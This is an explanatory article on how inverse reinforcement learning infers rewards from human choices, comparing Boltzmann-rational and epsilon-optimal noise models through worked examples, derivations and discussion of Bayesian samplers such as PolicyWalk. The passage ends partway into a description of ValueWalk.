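# Boltzmann-rational and epsilon-optimal models of human error in reward inference

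## Inferring rewards from imperfect choices

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the task of inferring what an agent, such as a driver or an animal, wants by observing what it does. A reward function represents these wants by assigning a number to each step the agent can take. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts with a reward function and looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Because people make mistakes, inferring their wants from their choices requires an assumption about how they err, called a noise model. Two simple noise models differ in whether they treat bad mistakes as rarer than mild ones. In the Boltzmann-rational model, people choose an action less often the worse it is. In the epsilon-optimal model, they take a best action at a fixed rate and otherwise pick any of the others with equal probability.

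The question of how to infer rewards from behaviour goes back to Russell (1998), *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) first treated it formally, for an agent that behaves optimally. By then, economists had been working on much the same problem for over a decade under the name "dynamic discrete choice". Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest published application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and it improved route recommendations by 16 to 24 per cent.

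How much the errors matter depends on what the inferred reward is for. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish between using it to imitate an expert and using it to learn what a person wants. A wrong reward function is acceptable for imitation if it helps the machine imitate the expert, but not for learning what a person wants, because the aim there is to avoid mistaking the person's errors for preferences.

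### A commute as a decision problem

IRL researchers usually model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, the reward for each step, and a discount factor γ that gives later rewards less weight. "Markov" means what happens next depends only on the present state and action.

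As an invented example, suppose a woman travels to work each morning. From home she can take a direct train, which takes 40 minutes, walk, which takes 90, or take a 15-minute train to a junction and change there. Four times in five she catches the second train and arrives after another 15 minutes. Otherwise she must choose between waiting for the next train, which gets her to work in 45 minutes, and taking a bus, which gets her there in 35. The states are home, the junction on time, the junction late, and work. If she cares only about time, her reward is −1 for each minute the trip takes. The trip is short and always ends, so rewards can be left undiscounted (γ = 1).

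A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. To compare actions the observer needs their action values. The action value Q*(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect from taking action a in state s now and acting optimally ever after:

Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max Q*(s′, a′)

The sum runs over the states s′ that might come next, and the maximum over the actions a′ available there. For the train with a change this gives −15 + 0.8 × (−15) + 0.2 × (−35) = −34. The −35 is the value of taking the bus, which is the better choice for someone stuck at the junction. Q* is calculated as if this woman makes no further mistakes, so it is still −34 even if she always waits for the next train when she misses her connection.

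The value gap of an action is how far its action value falls below that of the best available action, in the units of the reward function. The table shows the values and gaps at home for the woman who cares only about minutes, and for one who also minds changing trains and would give up ten minutes to avoid a change.

| Action at home | Q*, minutes only | Value gap | Q*, minutes and a charge of 10 per change | Value gap |
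|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train with a change | −34 | 0 | −44 | 4 |
| Direct train | −40 | 6 | −40 | 0 |
| Walk | −90 | 56 | −90 | 50 |

An error is a choice with a value gap above zero. In the table, the direct train is an error for the first woman and the best choice for the second. Errors are hard to study because an observer can't count a person's errors without first assuming something about what she wants, which is what the observer is trying to find out.

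### From choices back to rewards

In the IRL problem the observer knows the timetable and sees the choices, but does not know the reward function. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed to treat this as a matter of updating beliefs. The observer starts with a prior, a probability for each candidate reward function before seeing any behaviour. Each choice then counts as evidence, and Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, the probability of each candidate afterwards:

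P(R | choices) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × … × P(aₙ | sₙ, R)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to"; dividing by the total over all candidates makes the posterior probabilities add up to one. The product after the prior is the likelihood, the probability of the observed choices if R were the true reward function. The probabilities of the individual choices can be multiplied because Ramachandran and Amir assume that the person follows one fixed policy throughout, so that, given R, Monday's choice does not change the probability of Tuesday's.

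Every factor in that product comes from the noise model. The framework doesn't dictate which noise model to use. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) point out in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that each model of the person yields a different likelihood function. Most of the work is computational, because a likelihood that depends on action values requires the observer to solve the whole decision problem again for each candidate reward function, perhaps thousands of times.

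The obvious noise model assumes no noise. Suppose the commuter never errs and takes the train with a change every morning for a year. If a change reduces her reward by the equivalent of c minutes, that train's action value is −34 − c, compared with −40 for the direct train, so the observer learns only that c is below 6. A penalty of five fits her behaviour perfectly, but so does a penalty of zero, or a negative one, which would mean that she enjoys the stop at the junction. Doubling every number in her reward function wouldn't change her choices either.

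The all-zero reward function also fits her behaviour, because it makes every action optimal. Ng and Russell already treated this ambiguity as the central difficulty. They characterised the full set of reward functions under which a given policy is optimal, found it large, and suggested heuristics for choosing one that best distinguishes the observed policy from other policies. More data of the same kind does not solve the problem. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that the reward stays undetermined even with perfect information about optimal behaviour.

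A Bayesian observer can at least tolerate this ambiguity, since a posterior can spread over many candidates. The likelihood also lowers the posterior probability of the all-zero function. If nothing matters to a woman and she chooses evenly among the three routes, she takes the train with a change on only a third of mornings. The probability that she takes it nineteen times in a row is (1/3)¹⁹, or about one in 1.2 billion, compared with a probability of one if she cares only about travel time.

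### One slip by a perfect chooser

On the twentieth morning she takes the direct train. Perhaps she was half asleep.

If the observer assumes she never makes mistakes, this one sleepy choice rules out the minutes-only reward function. That function gives the direct train probability zero, so the whole product is zero, regardless of the nineteen earlier mornings or any later ones. The reward function with a charge of ten per change is also ruled out, because it gave probability zero to the first trip. The all-zero function has a likelihood of (1/3)²⁰, roughly three in ten billion. If these three are the only candidates, its posterior probability is now exactly one, and the observer is certain that she wants nothing, even if the prior probability of the all-zero function was only one in a million.

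Considering more candidates does not help much. If the observer allows any penalty c for a change, only c = 6 fits her choices, because the two trains then tie and a perfect chooser may take either. The observer would conclude that she is exactly indifferent between them, although she picked one nineteen times out of twenty. Someone who never errs can vary her choices in the same state only when options tie, so an observer who assumes she never errs has to explain every lapse as indifference. Rawat and Rust call the same problem in economic data "statistical degeneracy". People in the same observed state typically make different choices, which a model with one optimal action per state cannot explain.

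We can instead allow her a small error rate, so that on any morning she takes her best option with probability 0.95 and each of the other two with probability 0.025. The likelihood of the twenty mornings under the minutes-only reward function then becomes 0.95¹⁹ × 0.025, or about 0.0094. This is about 33 million times the likelihood under the all-zero function, so the slip now carries only as much weight as common sense would give it. The exact error rate matters far less than whether it is above zero.

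The odd morning need not have been an error, since she may have had information that the observer lacked, such as a notice of delays at the junction. Economists build their models on this idea. In Rawat and Rust's account, the person always chooses optimally, but the observer cannot see some of the factors behind her choices, so they only look random. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, raise the same concern about medical records, where a clinician's decision can appear poor because the record omits what the clinician saw. This limits what can be said about human error, but an observer who lacks the information still needs a noise model to assign some probability to the choice it led to.

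A more radical proposal does without probabilities. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) require only an upper limit on how far each person's behaviour falls short of the best possible, and keep every reward function that respects the limit. In the commute example, taking the direct train once in twenty trips adds an average of 6/20 = 0.3 minutes a trip for the minutes-only traveller. A limit of 0.3 therefore keeps the minutes-only reward function despite the slip, along with any that sets the penalty for changing trains between zero and about 6.3 minutes. But the method requires knowing the limit beforehand, and it doesn't rank the reward functions it keeps. These always include reward functions that give every step the same number, so Kim and colleagues have to add further criteria to exclude them.

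According to Skalse and Abate, most current IRL algorithms assume that the person is optimal, that she is Boltzmann-rational, or that she maximises a mixture of reward and entropy (the randomness of her policy). They regard the first assumption as often unrealistic, since people make mistakes and have limited information and reasoning ability. Under the other two, the more reward a choice loses, the less often she makes it. The epsilon-optimal model is not one of these three, but similar models exist. Bajgar and colleagues list "sparse behaviour noise" models, in which the expert acts rationally apart from occasional deviations.

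The calculation with 0.95 and 0.025 used an epsilon-optimal model, which gives small and large errors the same probability. If the woman had walked on the twentieth morning instead of taking the direct train, the likelihood under the minutes-only reward function would still be 0.95¹⁹ × 0.025, and the odds against the all-zero function would still be 33 million to one. Yet the direct train was only six minutes slower than her fastest option, a difference a tired person could easily miss, while walking would have been 56 minutes slower. The size of a lapse may be a matter of chance, in which case it is not evidence of what she wants. It may also be that hardly anyone loses an hour by accident, in which case the walk would be a sign that she likes walking and that the minutes-only reward function leaves something out.

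## The two models of error defined

### The Boltzmann-rational model

For a person with reward function R who is in state s, the Boltzmann-rational model gives action a the probability

P(a | s, R) = exp(β × Q*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β × Q*(s, b))

The sum runs over every action b available in s, so the probabilities add up to one. The inverse temperature β sets how sharply an action's probability falls as its value gap grows. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the model in this form and cite Ramachandran and Amir as an example of its use. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes the model as the most popular one of random choice in reward inference. It is also the standard model of the people who compare pairs of answers to train language models, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026).

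For example, a person chooses once among three actions, A, B and C. Her reward function, R1, gives them the values 10, 9 and 0. Nothing follows the choice, so these rewards are also the action values. A is the best action, and B and C have value gaps of 1 and 10. With β = 1, the three exponentials are in the ratio 1 to 0.368 to 0.000045. Dividing each by their total gives probabilities of 73.1 per cent for A, 26.9 per cent for B and 0.003 per cent for C. She errs more than a quarter of the time, but she picks C only about once in 30,000 choices.

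Only differences between action values affect these probabilities. The odds of one action against another are exp(β × the difference in their values), so adding 100 to all three values leaves the probabilities unchanged. Doubling the values changes the probabilities to 88.1 per cent for A and 11.9 per cent for B, as doubling β would. This is why Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, considers it meaningless to talk about the right β before fixing the scale of the rewards.

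At β = 0, the person chooses each of the three actions with probability 1/3. As β grows towards infinity, her probability of choosing a best action approaches 1. Any tied actions have equal probabilities at every β. The formula also allows a negative β, which describes someone who favours the worse actions.

Q* leaves out the person's later mistakes, which makes it an odd choice for a model of error. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a self-consistent variant whose action values account for the person's own future errors. The difference is small in the commute. With β = 0.1 per minute, the woman who has missed her connection waits for the next train 27 per cent of the time instead of taking the faster bus. The value of the train with a change therefore falls from −34 to about −34.5. Cundy and Filan warn that a problem can have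 more than one self-consistent policy, although this caused them no trouble in practice. The formula with Q* gives only one policy.

### The epsilon-optimal model

Suppose that k of the actions available in s are best under R and the other m are not. The epsilon-optimal model gives action a the probability

P(a | s, R) = (1 − ε) / k if a is a best action, and ε / m if it is not

The error rate ε is the total probability of choosing something other than a best action. With ε = 0.3, the person with reward function R1 takes A 70 per cent of the time and B and C 15 per cent each. Replacing the values 10, 9 and 0 with any others that make A the single best action would give the same probabilities.

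At ε = 0 she never errs. She chooses at random when ε equals the fraction of actions that are not best, which is two thirds in this example. At higher values she picks A less often than she would by chance, and at ε = 1 she never picks it, which would be hard to do without knowing that A is best. If every action ties for best, as under the all-zero reward function, no action is an error, so the formula needs a special rule that the actions share a total probability of one.

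Melo and Lopes (2013), in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a model of this kind for a machine that asks an expert for demonstrations in the most informative situations. They give one probability to every best action and another, typically lower, to every other action. Their reasons are simplicity and ease of analysis, and they don't claim that people err this way. (They also write β for the probability of an error, so their β is not an inverse temperature.)

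Ties between best actions complicate the model. At the same error rate, each best action is less probable under a reward function that makes five actions best than under one that makes only one best. Melo and Lopes found such ties in their test problems, so they switched to a version that records only whether the person's choice was among the best actions. This version discards wrong reward functions more slowly.

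### Other uses of ε

The epsilon-optimal model is easy to confuse with "epsilon-greedy", a well-known rule in reinforcement learning. An epsilon-greedy agent takes the action with the highest estimated value with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise draws at random from all the actions, including the best one. With three actions and ε = 0.3, it takes the best action 80 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. Its error rate is therefore 0.2, and it would need ε = 0.45 to reproduce the 70, 15 and 15 per cent of the example. In general, its error rate is ε multiplied by the share of actions that are not best, so the conversion depends on the state.

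Papers do not use the names "epsilon-optimal" and "ε-greedy" consistently. *Agents and Devices* (2018), a paper on when a system's behaviour is better explained by a goal, uses the same formula given here for the epsilon-optimal model, including its treatment of ties, but calls the agent "ε-greedy". Anyone who takes an ε from one paper to another needs to check whether each paper's random draw includes the best action.

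The rules also serve different purposes. An exploring machine tries apparently worse actions because it may learn from them, while a noise model describes a person who fails to get what she wants. The Boltzmann formula also has both uses. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) treats it as a model of a person's inability to optimise, and notes that it could describe exploration only if β rose to infinity over time.

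A different confusion comes from reinforcement learning theory, which calls a policy "ε-optimal" if its expected reward is within ε of the best possible. This is a near-optimal policy, and here ε is an amount of reward, not a probability. Such a policy may err rarely or all the time, as four people with reward function R1 show:

| Behaviour under R1 | Error rate | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes B | 100% | 1.00 |
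| Takes A 95% of the time and C 5% | 5% | 0.50 |
| Boltzmann-rational, β = 1 | 26.9% | 0.27 |
| Epsilon-optimal, ε = 0.3 | 30% | 1.65 |

Only the Boltzmann-rational person would meet a limit of 0.3 on the average loss. The epsilon-optimal person errs almost as rarely but loses six times as much on average, because half of her errors carry a loss of 10.

### Deriving both models from maximum entropy

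The entropy of a probability distribution over actions is −Σ p(a) log p(a), which is zero when one action is certain and greatest when all are equally likely. According to the principle of maximum entropy, someone who knows only a few facts about a distribution should choose the one with the highest entropy that fits those facts, since any other would assume information they don't have.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, apply the principle to a single choice. Suppose the observer knows only the average value v of the actions that the person takes. The task is to make the entropy as large as possible while keeping Σ p(a) = 1 and Σ p(a) Q*(a) = v. The standard method attaches a multiplier to each constraint, λ to the total and β to the average value, and sets the derivative for each p(a) to zero:

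−log p(a) − 1 + λ + β × Q*(a) = 0

Solving for p(a) gives exp(β × Q*(a)) times a constant shared by all actions, which is the Boltzmann-rational model. The inverse temperature β is the multiplier on average value, and its size is set so that the average equals v. In the example, β = 1 corresponds to an average of about 9.73. A person could reach the same average by taking A 97.3 per cent of the time and C the rest, but the entropy would be 0.12, compared with 0.58 for the Boltzmann probabilities.

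Now suppose that the observer knows how often the person takes a best action but nothing about what her errors cost. The constraint on average value gives way to a constraint that the best actions have total probability 1 − ε. This is the same as fixing the average of an artificial payoff that is 1 for a best action and 0 for any other. The same steps lead to

p(a) ∝ exp(b) for a best action, and p(a) ∝ 1 for any other

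The epsilon-optimal model is a Boltzmann model in which the person gets one point for choosing a best action and none for choosing any other. All best actions are therefore equally likely to be chosen, and the other actions are equally likely among themselves. The inverse temperature is b = log((1 − ε)m / (εk)), where ε is the probability of error, k is the number of best actions, and m is the number of other actions. For ε = 0.3 and three actions, one of which is best, b is about 1.54.

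Maximum entropy therefore can't settle which model to use, because it only turns what the observer knows about the person into probabilities, and the disagreement is over what the observer knows. Jeon and colleagues write that the Boltzmann-rational model describes a bounded person "without implicitly adding in any other assumptions about the human's choice". This is fair if one accepts their constraint, but the constraint already measures errors by how much reward they lose.

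They also claim that the model is equivalent to "satisficing", Herbert Simon's term for picking an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. They get this result by representing a satisficer as someone whose average reward equals a threshold. In Simon's sense, a person content with anything worth at least 8 would take whichever of A and B she noticed first, and never C. If she noticed each first half the time, no β would fit her, because A and B are equally likely only when β = 0, and then the model would also give C a probability of one third.

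The derivation here concerns one choice. Applied to whole sequences of choices, the principle leads to a separate method, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

### Misjudged values and slips of the hand

One psychological explanation for the Boltzmann-rational model is that people misjudge how good their options are. The person perceives each action's value plus a random disturbance, and takes the action that looks best. Economists call this a random utility model, and Daniel McFadden did much to develop it. In the example, the person chooses B when its disturbance exceeds A's by more than 1, which is common, and C only when its disturbance exceeds A's by more than 10, which almost never happens.

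The exact probabilities depend on the shape of the disturbances. If they are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right, they produce the Boltzmann formula, and a smaller spread gives a larger β. Pitis cites a 1977 result by Yellott that, when there are at least three actions, Gumbel disturbances are the only independent, identically distributed ones that keep the odds between two actions the same regardless of which other actions are available.

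This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. The psychologist Duncan Luce made it the basis of his theory of choice in 1959, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) presents the Boltzmann-rational model as an instance of his axiom. The axiom alone doesn't produce an exponential, since it lets each option have any positive weight. *LESS is More* (2020) assumes that an option's weight is an exponential function of its reward. Pitis derives the exponential from a stronger form of the axiom, in which the odds between two actions depend only on the difference between their values, together with the condition that better actions are more likely.

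The exponential form follows because the odds of A against C must equal the odds of A against B times the odds of B against C. The differences in value for these pairs are 10, 1 and 9, so the odds for a difference of 10 must be the product of the odds for 1 and for 9. The same must hold for any two differences and their sum, and the only increasing functions that turn sums into products are exponentials. The argument needs three actions. With only two, any increasing function of the difference would satisfy the axiom, so the axiom doesn't single out the Boltzmann formula.

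The epsilon-optimal model breaks both of Pitis's conditions. B is far better than C but no more likely to be chosen, and the odds of choosing the better option are 4.67 to 1 for a difference of 1 but even for a difference of 9. However, Pitis offers the axioms as rules for how an agent should choose, and contrasts this with Luce's aim of describing human choice, so these violations are not evidence about people.

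Cundy and Filan mention another interpretation of β, based on work by Ortega and Braun. A person starts out indifferent among her options and has limited energy to find out which are good. The more energy she can spend, the higher β is. On this account, her errors come from stopping the search early.

A slip of the hand more naturally explains the errors in the epsilon-optimal model. The person knows which action is best and means to take it, but takes another by accident. Game theorists call such slips "trembles", a term from the work of Reinhard Selten, who in 1975 assumed that players make every possible move with at least some tiny probability. He used this assumption to discard strategies that make sense only if nobody ever errs. The epsilon-optimal model goes further by making all trembles equally likely, which Selten did not require.

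Roger Myerson replied in 1978 that players have reason to guard against their worst slips, so worse slips should be rarer. He required each move to be at most a small fraction as likely as any better move. If the fraction is 0.3, the person in the example could take A 72 per cent of the time, B 22 per cent and C 6 per cent. Myerson's rule uses only the ranking of the moves, so a move that is only slightly worse than the best must still be much less likely. In the Boltzmann-rational model, it would be almost as likely as the best move.

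Myerson's objection is persuasive when taking care prevents slips and the person knows beforehand which ones would be serious. It is less persuasive for someone who misreads a label, because she doesn't know there is anything to guard against. Experiments are needed to determine whether people's errors fit either description.

### Near ties, disasters and copied options

The models differ most on menus where the value gaps are very small or very large, or where some options are copies of others. In the table, β is always 1 and ε is always 0.3, and each option's probability includes the probabilities of any copies.

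| Menu | Boltzmann-rational: A, B, C | Epsilon-optimal: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| R1 (10, 9, 0) | 73.1%, 26.9%, 0.003% | 70%, 15%, 15% |
| B worth 9.99 | 50.2%, 49.7%, 0.002% | 70%, 15%, 15% |
| B worth 10 | 50.0%, 50.0%, 0.002% | 35%, 35%, 30% |
| C worth −1,000 | 73.1%, 26.9%, practically 0 | 70%, 15%, 15% |
| Ten copies of C added | 73.1%, 26.9%, 0.04% | 70%, 2.5%, 27.5% |
| Ten copies of B added | 19.8%, 80.2%, 0.001% | 70%, 27.5%, 2.5% |

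The Boltzmann-rational model handles near ties well. As B approaches A in value, the probabilities of choosing them converge, as one would expect of someone who can barely tell them apart. In the epsilon-optimal model, the person still picks A nearly five times as often as B when their values differ by a hundredth of a point. If A and B tie exactly, the probability of C doubles from 15 to 30 per cent, although nothing about C has changed, because C is now the only error and takes the whole error rate. The epsilon-greedy rule would not have this defect, since it would give C 10 per cent with or without the tie.

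Neither model is convincing when one option is a disaster. If choosing C means a loss of 1,000, the epsilon-optimal person still picks it about one time in seven and loses an average of 152 per choice. The Boltzmann-rational person has a negligible chance of ever picking it. Lowering β raises that chance, but it also makes small errors more common. To give C a chance of one in a million, β has to fall to about 0.013, and the person then chooses between A and B almost at random. A single β can't describe someone who is reliable in small matters and has a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophic mistake.

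Adding ten more copies of C barely changes the Boltzmann-rational person's choices, because the eleven copies together still have a tiny probability. The odds of A against B stay at 2.7 to 1. In the epsilon-optimal model, the total error rate stays at 30 per cent, but twelve options now share it instead of two. The probability of B therefore drops from 15 to 2.5 per cent, and the odds of A against B rise from 4.7 to 28. Fixing b at 1.54 instead of ε at 0.3 would keep the odds constant, but the probability of A would fall to 28 per cent and the person would be wrong 72 per cent of the time. An observer who uses the epsilon-optimal model in states with different numbers of actions has to decide whether to hold the odds or the total error rate constant.

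The Boltzmann-rational model does worse when a good option is duplicated. With ten more copies of B, the probability of A falls from 73.1 to 19.8 per cent, although the person has no real new alternatives. *LESS is More* calls this the duplicates problem. In random-utility terms, the formula gives every copy its own independent disturbance, so B gets eleven chances to look better than A. But a person who misjudges B would presumably misjudge all its copies in the same way.

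Pitis gives an example with eleven answers of equal value, ten of which paraphrase one another. The Boltzmann-rational model puts about 91 per cent of the probability on the paraphrases and 9 per cent on the one answer that differs. The epsilon-optimal model does no better, since all eleven answers are best and therefore equally probable.

As a remedy, Pitis recommends McFadden's nested logit model, in which the person first chooses a group of similar options and then one option within the group. If the eleven copies of B form one group and count as perfect substitutes, the group is worth 9, the same as B alone, and the probability of choosing A returns to 73.1 per cent. To use this model, the observer has to know which options the person regards as similar. *LESS is More* addresses the same problem for the paths a robot might follow, which vary continuously and do not come in ready-made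 groups.

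## How each model updates beliefs in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

### Three explanations for twenty choices

Suppose the person choosing among A, B and C makes the choice twenty times, taking A fourteen times, B five times and C once. An observer considers three candidate reward functions. R1, as before, gives A, B and C the values 10, 9 and 0. R2 gives them 10, 0 and 9, and R3 gives them 9, 10 and 0.

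To compare two candidate reward functions, the observer divides the probability of each choice under one by its probability under the other, then multiplies these ratios together. Adding the logarithms of the ratios is easier, and with natural logarithms the unit of evidence is the nat. One nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and ten nats by about 22,000. The table shows the evidence for R1 from each choice, with β = 1 and ε = 0.3.

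| Choice | R1 against R2, Boltzmann-rational | R1 against R2, epsilon-optimal | R1 against R3, Boltzmann-rational | R1 against R3, epsilon-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each A (14 times) | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1.54 |
| Each B (5 times) | +9 | 0 | −1 | −1.54 |
| C (once) | −9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 36 | 0 | 9 | 13.9 |

All three candidates contain the same three reward values, so the denominators of the Boltzmann formula are equal and cancel. Each choice therefore changes the log odds between two candidates by β times the difference in the chosen action's value. B is worth 9 more under R1 than under R2, and C is worth 9 less, so five Bs and one C give 5 × 9 − 9 = 36 nats, which multiplies the odds of R1 over R2 by about 4 × 10¹⁵. A is worth 10 under both, so the fourteen As add nothing and all the evidence comes from her errors.

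An observer who assumes the epsilon-optimal model learns nothing from the same errors. A is best under both R1 and R2, so each of her choices is equally probable under both. Her choosing B five times as often as C is therefore not evidence for either reward function.

To compare R1 and R3, both observers count how many more times she chose A than B, which is nine. Each of those nine choices adds β times the gap between A and B in the Boltzmann-rational model, which is one nat here, and log(0.7/0.15) = 1.54 nats in the epsilon-optimal model, whatever the gap. The Boltzmann-rational total is lower, at 9 nats compared with 13.9, because only in that model does a small gap make a preference for A weaker evidence about which is better. With a wider gap, the order reverses. If the candidates were (10, 5, 0) and (5, 10, 0), the same choices would give 45 nats in the Boltzmann-rational model and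 still 13.9 in the epsilon-optimal one.

If the three candidates start with equal probabilities, the Boltzmann observer ends up 99.99 per cent sure of R1. The epsilon-optimal observer gives R1 and R2 a probability of one half each, and R3 about one in two million. Both observers expect her to choose A from the same three options, but the difference matters if A sells out and a machine has to choose for her. The Boltzmann observer would pick B, while the epsilon-optimal observer would have to choose at random between an option worth 9 and one worth nothing.

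If the person's errors are independent of their cost, six errors will include at least five Bs about one time in nine. In that case, the 36 nats would come from a coincidence, and the epsilon-optimal observer would not be wasting data.

### Slopes and steps

The same contrast holds for any set of choices. Suppose there is one best action in every state and m others. If a reward function's best action matches the person's choice K times out of n, its log-likelihood in the epsilon-optimal model is

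log L = K × log((1 − ε)m / ε) + n × log(ε / m)

Only K in this formula depends on the reward function. An observer can therefore score a candidate reward function by counting agreements, and two candidates with the same best actions in the observed states always get the same score.

For n choices from one menu, the Boltzmann-rational model gives

log L = −β × (sum of the value gaps of the chosen actions) − n × log Σ exp(−β × value gap)

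where the last sum runs over all the actions on the menu. The first term is a charge for the reward she gave up. Under R1 she gave up 15 in total, five from the Bs and ten from the C. The second term penalises reward functions with small gaps. Without it the observer could excuse every error by supposing that nothing matters to her. Under R1 it costs another 6.3 nats, for a log-likelihood of −21.3.

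To see the shapes of the two likelihoods, fix A at 10 and C at 0 and vary only the value of B.

| Value of B | Log-likelihood, Boltzmann-rational (β = 1) | Log-likelihood, epsilon-optimal (ε = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −60.0 | −16.4 |
| 5 | −35.1 | −16.4 |
| 8 | −22.5 | −16.4 |
| 9 | −21.3 | −16.4 |
| 10 | −23.9 | −21.2 |
| 11 | −31.3 | −30.2 |
| 12 | −42.5 | −30.2 |

The Boltzmann column peaks when B is worth about 8.9 and falls on both sides. At the peak, the model predicts that she takes B exactly a quarter of the time, which matches her choices. The epsilon-optimal column is flat while B is worth less than A, drops by 13.9 nats when B overtakes A, and is flat again. (The value at 10 is for an exact tie, where both options count as best.) Within each flat stretch the likelihood is constant, so the relative probabilities of any two values of B stay the same as in the prior.

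The slope of the log-likelihood affects how a computer can search for good reward functions. In the Boltzmann model, the slope is the number of Bs she chose minus the number the model predicts, multiplied by β. At a value of 9, the model predicts 5.4 and she chose 5, so the slope is slightly negative and the program should try a smaller value. In the epsilon-optimal model, the slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined, so a program that follows the slope would get no guidance from the choices.

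Real decision problems have many states, and the reward in one state affects the action values in others. *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2011) proves that the optimal action values, Q*, are still convex in the rewards and differentiable almost everywhere. The Boltzmann likelihood can therefore be maximized by gradient ascent, although it may have several local maxima. The paper also defines the "reward optimality region" of a policy as the set of all reward functions under which that policy is optimal, which is bounded by linear inequalities. Under the epsilon-optimal model, the likelihood is constant within each region, so inference is a search for the right region.

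### Ramachandran and Amir's sampler

Ramachandran and Amir introduced the Boltzmann likelihood to Bayesian IRL with very little argument. They assume that the expert is trying to maximise reward, so actions with higher Q* should be more likely, and this effect should be stronger the more the observer trusts the expert's ability. An exponential has this property and is, they write, "easy to reason with". They write β as α and describe it as the observer's degree of confidence in the expert. They explicitly exclude an expert who explores with an epsilon-greedy policy.

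With more than a few candidate reward functions, the observer cannot list them all, and the posterior has no simple formula. Ramachandran and Amir sample from it by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits each reward function roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. Their version, PolicyWalk, moves on a grid of possible reward functions. It starts at a random point and finds the optimal policy there. At each step it picks a neighbouring point, which has slightly different rewards, and calculates the current policy's value under them. If some action is now better than the one the policy prescribes, PolicyWalk updates the policy, which usually takes only a few iterations because the rewards have changed little. It then moves to the new point with certainty if that point is more probable than the current one. Otherwise, it moves with a probability equal to the new point's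 posterior probability divided by the current point's.

This kind of walk doesn't need slopes, so it would also work with the epsilon-optimal model. In the example, it would move freely among values of B below 10 and accept a step to a value above 10 about once in a million attempts.

Ramachandran and Amir give a proof that, under a uniform prior, the number of steps PolicyWalk needs grows only with the square of the number of states. The proof has a gap because it treats the denominator of the Boltzmann formula as a constant, although the denominator depends on the reward function. Without the denominator, a reward function that gives 10 to all three actions would score 200 on the twenty choices and beat R1, which would score 185. With it, R1 scores higher, but by only 0.7 nats, because the one choice of C, which has a low reward under R1, counts heavily against it. The proof also requires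 rewards that shrink as the number of states grows. Ramachandran and Amir consider this harmless because the rewards can be multiplied by a constant afterwards, but at a fixed β, smaller rewards describe a person who chooses more randomly.

Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write out the denominator in full and modify PolicyWalk so that the absolute values of the reward weights add up to one. They use the samples to check a robot's policy before anyone relies on it. For each sampled reward function, they calculate how much worse the policy does than the best one, and then report a level that the loss is unlikely to exceed. The result depends on the noise model used to produce the samples. For a machine that picks B once A has sold out, an epsilon-optimal posterior split between R1 and R2 would give an even chance of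 losing 9, while the Boltzmann posterior would give almost no chance.

Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on random decision problems with 10 to 1,000 states, using two simulated imperfect experts. One was a learning program that they stopped before it had found the best policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. Their method recovered both the rewards and good policies substantially better than Ng and Russell's algorithm. Neither expert picked actions by the Boltzmann formula, so the method evidently tolerates some other kinds of error, although the algorithm it was compared with was designed for an expert who makes no errors.

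### The average reward function and the most probable one

Ramachandran and Amir recommend that a machine follow the policy that is optimal for the average of the sampled reward functions, and prove that this policy has the smallest expected loss over the posterior. This holds because the value of a fixed policy is a linear function of the rewards, so its average value equals its value under the average reward.

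Choi and Kim object that the posterior mean averages over many reward functions that do not fit the behaviour. In their example, an expert moves among five states in a row. One action usually moves her to the right, and the other sends her back to the left end. She always tries to move right. Even with a prior centred on the true rewards, the optimal action at the left end under the posterior mean is to go back. Under the single most probable reward function, known as the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, moving right is optimal in every state.

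The two results are compatible. Ramachandran and Amir's policy is the best in expectation under the posterior, but it can still differ from what the expert did. Choi and Kim compared the approaches on grid problems with the same Boltzmann likelihood. The MAP estimate led to a better policy in seven of the eight cases where PolicyWalk produced a result. It also handled the largest problems, for which they report no PolicyWalk result.

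With an epsilon-optimal likelihood, the MAP estimate would depend even more on the prior. Multiple reward functions would share the highest likelihood, so the prior alone would determine which of them the observer reports. If R1 and R2 had equal prior probability, there would be no unique MAP estimate.

### Sampling action values instead of rewards

PolicyWalk uses most of its computation to solve the decision problem repeatedly. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026), which sorts people into types with different rewards, still lists this as one of the field's basic difficulties.

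ValueWalk, a method that Bajgar and colleagues published in 2024, avoids most of the cost by working backwards. It proposes a set of action values first and derives the rewards from them:

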